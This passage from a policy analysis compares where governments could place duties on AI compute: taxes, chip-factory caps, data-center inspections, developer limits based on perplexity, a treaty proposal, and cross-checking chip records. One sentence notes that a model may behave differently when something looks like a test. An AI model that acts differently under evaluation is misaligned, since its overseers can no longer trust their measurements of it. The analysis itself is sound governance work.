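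Faivre and Cen suggest choosing between them by when the harm happens. If harm grows each time someone uses a service, a tax on use is natural. If merely creating the product does irreversible harm, as in their example of releasing a frontier model without safeguards, the charge belongs earlier. But a tax at any stage is a weak tool for that case, because a developer who can pay is free to proceed, whereas a training rule can forbid the run. A token tax also collects nothing until the model is on sale.

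### Whether a tax would send computing abroad

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research group, opposes all such taxes. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that an American tax would push investment to other countries without slowing AI worldwide. It names Brazil and Mexico as popular new sites for data centers and notes the long-standing ambitions of the United Arab Emirates. It also argues that the tax would raise the cost of AI for American companies and slow productivity growth.

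The two objections partly conflict. If computing moved abroad and escaped the tax, American companies could often buy it there at the old price. If they had to pay more, the tax would still be reaching them. For a government that wanted to slow AI, higher costs would be part of the purpose.

A small tax might not drive many data centers away anyway. Michel uses estimates that put existing taxes on the model data center at about $26 million a year in Santa Clara County and $8 million in Charlotte, North Carolina. The difference is almost three times the $6.6 million a 3% federal tax would add, yet companies still run many data centers in Santa Clara County. Some are there to be close to customers, so this is weaker evidence about training, which can happen almost anywhere with enough power.

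The best reply is to tax computing where people use it. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a company would owe Greece tax on a sale to a customer there whether the model ran in Athens or Abu Dhabi, so moving the servers would not reduce the tax. Many governments already collect sales taxes on foreign digital services this way, through the seller. Smaller countries would also gain revenue from AI that others build. They may face political obstacles, since the United States threatened tariffs over earlier European taxes on digital services.

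This reply works for revenue but not for training. A company that trains a prohibited model abroad has made no sale, and it may never offer the model to the public. To stop the training run, a government would need some control over the foreign data center or its chips. The United States already has partial control through the November export rule, which covers advanced chips going to Brazil.

### Limits on the model itself

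The last option is to attach the duty to the model itself, and the people who build the most capable models have begun to propose this. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

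A limit of this kind needs a score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. In simple terms,

perplexity = 1 / typical probability the model gave to the token that came next

If a model typically gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agree not to go below. Researchers often use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

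Perplexity has an advantage over a training threshold that counts operations. It will still reflect a model's ability if a better algorithm lets a developer reach that ability with a tenth of the computing. Developers can also monitor perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop before they reached the limit, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late.

The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it ignores everything after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from having models reason before they answer. If OpenAI had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, it might still have been free to release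 GPT-5.2.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses for the test. Mowshowitz thinks this matters less at first, when the most useful information is how quickly each company's models are improving. It would matter a great deal for a law that held every company to the same score.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarizes the argument, a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Developers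 could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

Kaplan's objection resembles economists' objection to taxing sulfur in coal. People respond to a rule mostly by changing what it measures, and here the unmeasured alternative may be more dangerous. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of what the finished model can do, and Pachocki also suggested other measurements. The tests would detect gains from reinforcement learning. But developers can train for a known test, and a model may behave differently in what looks like a test.

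Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the proposal's first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit. Each company would measure its own models, including unreleased ones. An outside inspector could repeat the measurement on any model the company handed over, but would learn nothing from it about a better model the company had kept back. To look for one, the inspector would have to find out how the company had used its chips.

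## Step five: choose one stage or combine several

An inspector looking for a secret model needs records from the data center, and also records from the factory to check whether the data center has declared all its chips. That is a reason to put duties on several stages. But each added stage costs money and burdens more companies, so it helps to work out first what a single stage would cost.

### A worked comparison

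Mansur's rule for fuel adds the cost of supervising firms to the cheap emission cuts that a badly placed duty gives up. For AI, the bigger loss is likely to be harmless computing that a rule prevents because it cannot tell harmless uses from dangerous ones:

cost of a stage = harmless computing lost + (number of firms × cost of supervising each firm)

Suppose a government wants to stop prohibited training runs. It could cap the output of chip factories, inspect data centers or supervise developers. The inputs in the table are illustrative. The $7 billion of lost computing is 1% of the roughly $700 billion that the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers this year.

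| Duty | Number supervised | Yearly cost for each | Total supervision | Harmless computing lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on factory output | 10 plants | $20 million | $0.2 billion | $7 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Inspection of data centers | 300 sites | $5 million | $1.5 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| Supervision of developers | 40 companies | $10 million | $0.4 billion | $0 | $0.4 billion |

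Although the factories are the cheapest to supervise, the cap costs the most overall. It saves $1.3 billion a year compared with supervising the data centers, but the computing lost is worth more than five times that.

Both kinds of entries in the fifth column are debatable. Data center inspections would probably prevent some harmless work, since companies with secrets might avoid inspected sites. The 1% for the factory cap is also a placeholder. A company that cannot buy chips keeps its money, so society loses only the difference between the computing's value and its cost. But a strict cap, such as the earlier example of 2 million H100-equivalents a year, would prevent far more than 1% of computing.

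So far the comparison leaves out the reason for having a rule, which is that someone might carry out a prohibited run. Suppose the factory cap lowers the yearly chance of such a run by 10 percentage points more than either alternative does. It is then the best choice only if

reduction in risk × expected damage from a run > extra cost of the cap

The cap costs $5.7 billion more than inspecting data centers, so it is the better choice when the expected damage per prohibited run exceeds $57 billion. It costs $6.8 billion more than supervising developers, which raises the threshold to $68 billion for that comparison. Expected damage is an average over all prohibited runs, including those that do no damage. If one prohibited run in 20 did $1.2 trillion of damage and the rest did none, the average would be $60 billion, and the cap would be better than inspecting data centers but worse than supervising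 developers.

The next table shows the expected damage above which the factory cap beats supervising developers, for different amounts of harmless computing lost and different reductions in risk.

| Harmless computing lost | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk falls by 10 points | Risk falls by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $680 billion | $68 billion | $34 billion |
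| 5% | $3.5 trillion | $348 billion | $174 billion |

Nobody has measured these two inputs, yet they matter far more than the cost of supervision. If supervising each developer cost twice as much, the $68 billion would fall only to $64 billion. The number of firms hardly affects the answer here, though it settled the question for gasoline because there were so many cars.

The reduction in risk is especially doubtful in the early years, because a factory cap does not affect chips already in use. The 10-point reduction might be realistic after five or ten years but much too high for the first year.

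Instead of a cap, the factory duty could be only to record each processor and its buyer. Supervising the factories would still cost about $0.2 billion, but almost no harmless computing would be lost. Adding these records to data center inspections would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one percentage point and the expected damage exceeded $20 billion. Supervising all three stages would cost $2.1 billion a year, less than a third of the cost of the cap. With these numbers, a government that wants to stop training runs should require records at the factory and set limits further downstream.

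### Stages for each aim

That answer holds for one aim. The table gives a starting point for all four.

| Aim | Main duty | Useful second duty | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the growth of total compute | Fabs and packagers limit their output | Toolmakers restrict sales to fabs outside the rule; data centers register installed chips | Outside producers that can expand quickly |
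| Deny chips to certain buyers | Chip sellers and cloud companies check their customers | Packagers record each processor; owners prove where it is | More buyers who rent chips instead of buying them |
| Stop particular training runs | Developers get approval or stay below a limit | Data centers verify what chips are doing; factories record shipments | Algorithms that let small clusters do the same work |
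| Raise revenue | Data center operators or sellers of AI services pay a tax on receipts | Usually none | Companies that can easily serve customers from abroad |

One stage is usually enough only when the aim is revenue, because a missed taxpayer costs the government only money. For the other aims, anything the main duty misses may cause irreversible harm, so a second chance to detect it is worth more.

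A government that wants both to slow the growth of compute and to keep chips from particular buyers may need two main duties. A limit on factory output would not keep chips from a particular buyer, because that buyer could outbid others for the chips that remained. Customer checks would not slow the growth of compute as long as permitted buyers were waiting to buy every chip.

### A treaty that covers every stage

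*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan for combining stages. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that places duties on factories, data centers and developers. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks until researchers know how to do so safely.

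Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its owner installed it in a declared data center. They would also monitor high-bandwidth memory makers and testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also limit yearly production, but only to keep a country from building enough capacity to quit the treaty and reach superintelligence quickly. Factories could still replace old chips and expand modestly.

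Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Each country would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Owners would keep their chips, and those who had to move a small cluster into a larger data center could keep using it remotely.

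Developers could not train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to hand over their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that predate the treaty would remain in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

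The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest legal size could therefore start a medium-sized run without approval, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. If the treaty allowed undeclared clusters of 1,600 chips, a prohibited run would take about a week.

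Better algorithms would upset this balance. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. The largest cluster allowed to go undeclared would then have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. To avoid this, the treaty would restrict research into better general methods of training AI. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It would also be hard to enforce, because ideas can't be tracked by serial number as chips can. The treaty would rely instead on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

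Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to locate sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their proposed treaty sets its threshold at 16 chips, though they describe its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

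They also considered a stricter version that would destroy existing chips and end production. A country that broke such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. They decided against the stricter version because chips have large benefits and they thought monitoring was feasible. This is the cost rule's trade-off between harmless computing and lower risk.

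The choice of stages depends heavily on how much damage one expects. Scher and colleagues start from the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. For anyone who agrees, the difference between $57 billion and $68 billion does not matter, and the best design is the one that lowers the risk most. Someone who thinks a prohibited run would do $10 billion of damage on average should supervise developers and leave factory output alone, unless a cap would cost very little. Governments are currently closer to the second view, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to it gradually, starting with measures that make each country's AI work more visible to the others.

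### How the records check each other

Even without the treaty's bans, its records would be useful. If factories report what they ship and data centers report what they hold, an inspector can look for chips that disappear in between:

missing chips = previous count + deliveries − chips destroyed − sales to small owners − present count

For example, suppose a country's data centers declare a million chips. Over the next 90 days, factories deliver 200,000 more to the country. Inspectors certify the destruction of 30,000 old chips, and 20,000 go to owners too small to need a declared site. The data centers should now hold 1,150,000. If they declare only 1,120,000, then 30,000 chips are missing, which may be enough for three clusters able to train a frontier model. The treaty would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report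 30,000 failures and keep the chips running elsewhere.

The sum cannot reveal a chip that was missing from the first count. If a country hid 50,000 chips before it made its first declaration, every later total would still balance. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, because 50,000 can do the same work however many others exist. They reject the argument that hidden chips would soon stop mattering because new chips will far outnumber old ones. A serious agreement would therefore need a search for existing chips as well as a register.

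Inspectors could make similar comparisons at other stages. If each processor uses eight stacks of memory, a packager that receives 1.6 million stacks should produce about 200,000 processors, minus defects. If it reported only 150,000, it would have to explain the missing 50,000. A data center that used much more electricity than its declared chips need might have undeclared ones.

A regulator can also use a data center's logs to check what a developer reports. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reported run of 10^23 operations should take about 69,000 chip-hours. If the logs show that the run used 200,000 chip-hours, either the chips were very inefficient or the run was larger than the developer reported.

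These checks can fail together. If three checks each independently missed 20% of secret projects, fewer than 1% would escape all three. But a state with a secret chip factory could defeat all of them at once, because its chips would not appear in any shipping record, register or training report. *The Closing Window* maps how failures in one part of such a system worsen failures in another. For instance, untracked chips make it more dangerous when developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

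*The Closing Window* also sorts these failures by how easily governments could reverse them. If owners fooled the monitoring equipment, governments could recover by switching to better equipment or more intrusive inspections. It would be difficult to undo losing track of chips, and almost impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model. Extra checks are therefore most useful before chips disperse and before training begins.

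### Carbon systems that combine stages

Carbon regulators already match records from two stages. California requires permits from fuel suppliers and from large plants, including the cement, glass and steel plants listed in the California Code of Regulations' *Section 95811*. Since the same gas supplier may serve both a home and a cement plant, the California Air Resources Board's *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* include a rule for separating them. In essence,

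supplier's obligation = emissions from all gas delivered − emissions from gas delivered to plants with their own permits

The supplier reports what it delivered to each plant, the plant reports what it received, and the board uses the plant's figure to reconcile the two. The supplier saves money by overstating its deliveries, while the plant saves money by understating what it received, so if either cheats, their figures should disagree.

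Chip companies would not always have opposite interests. A factory under an output cap would like to report fewer chips, and so would a data center that wanted to hide some. If both left out the same chips, their totals would still match. Inspectors would still need to do their own count of processors at the packager, or compare its output with the memory delivered to it.

A deposit could give sellers a reason to make sure buyers register their processors. The seller would pay the government a deposit on each processor and get it back when the buyer registered the processor in a declared data center. Mansur mentions research on deposit-refund systems as one way to combine upstream and downstream rules while keeping supervision costs low. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or a little over $31,000 each, so a $10,000 deposit would add about a third to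 the cost of an unregistered processor. That might discourage a reseller with thin margins, but a government determined to build a secret data center would pay it.

California also has a sensible way of handling exemptions. According to the California Code of Regulations, when the state temporarily excuses certain heating and cogeneration plants from holding permits, the obligation passes to their gas supplier, so the emissions stay covered. A chip law could similarly keep the seller responsible for every processor until a registered buyer took over.

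The European Union will do something similar once ETS2, its system for fuel suppliers, is running. A supplier can subtract fuel sold to a plant in the original carbon market only if the plant confirms that it burned the fuel there. If the plant stores the fuel, the supplier can subtract it for one year but must add it back the next year unless the plant has since burned it. These rules add paperwork, but combining the two systems will raise coverage from about 40% of the EU's emissions to roughly 75%, according to Euronews (2025).

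### Charging only once

These subtractions also prevent double charging. Suppose permits cost $50 a ton. Without the subtraction, a power plant would buy a permit for each ton it emitted and also pay for the gas supplier's permit through a higher gas price. It would be willing to spend up to $100 to avoid a ton of emissions that did $50 of damage. Mansur says the regulated supply chains in a combined system must not "cross", so that nobody pays for the same carbon twice. He adds that the two groups should be able to trade permits with each other, because a power plant may be able to cut emissions more cheaply than a refinery.

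AI taxes could overlap in the same way. A tax on chip sales and a tax on data center receipts would both fall on the same computing. Under the Senate staff's plan, operators could also pay tax on the chip tax itself, because a large operator's minimum receipts depend partly on what its equipment cost. Suppose a 1% chip tax added $10 million to the price of $1 billion worth of chips. If the law eventually counted the whole cost, the operator would owe another $360,000 at a 20% markup and a 3% receipts tax. That amount is small, but it would grow with either tax rate. The staff are already considering a credit for a related problem, when an operator pays tax on its minimum receipts one year and on its actual receipts the next.

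Charging at two stages of the same supply chain can make sense. Weisbach and colleagues would split a carbon tax between extraction and use so that the two rates add up to the damage from a ton of emissions. Two charges can also serve different aims, such as a fee on chips to slow total growth in compute and a permit price for high-risk training, but lawmakers should then set each rate with the other in mind.

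Unlike payments, reports on the same chip should come from both the factory and the data center, because an inspector with only one record has nothing to compare it with. If companies complain about duplicate paperwork, the government can let them use the same serial numbers and forms, but it should not drop either report.

### A checklist for judging a proposal

The following questions apply to a duty at any stage. Each comes with a sign that lawmakers may have chosen the stage badly.

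- Which aim does the proposal serve, and which aim wins if two conflict? It is a bad sign if officials measure success by something else, such as tax collected, while the problem they set out to solve gets worse.
- What event triggers the duty, and who must comply? If a designer, a packager and a reseller can each point to one of the others, the law has left this open.
- Can that company find out what it needs to know? The stage is wrong if companies obey the law in full and forbidden buyers still get chips, or prohibited runs still happen.
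- How much of the world's AI compute does the duty reach, counting chips already in use and chips made abroad? Rapid growth outside the rule suggests that the stage is too easy to replace.
- How much harmless computing would the rule prevent or charge for? If exemptions and refunds come to cover most of the computing, the government is regulating users after all, and should consider doing so directly.
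- Could companies comply just by rearranging who gets what? California forbids electricity importers to swap dirty power for clean power in order to owe fewer permits, but such a ban requires the regulator to judge motive. A cloud company that moves customers between sites without changing its total computing may be doing the same thing.
- Who keeps a second record, and would that company gain from the same lie? Records that never disagree are suspicious, because honest counts of millions of chips will contain mistakes.
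- Does anyone pay twice for the same harm? One sign is a company that splits or merges with its supplier mainly to avoid one of the charges.
- Who can change the limits as algorithms improve, and how quickly? A cluster of training runs just below the threshold suggests that developers are designing around it.
- If the duty fails, can the government undo the damage? A fine may be enough for unpaid tax. For a dangerous model, the duty has to apply before training ends.

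The Senate staff's tax does fairly well on this list as a way to raise money, apart from its gap on foreign data centers. It would fail the third question as a way to stop dangerous training, because an operator could pay the tax in full while a customer carried out a dangerous run.
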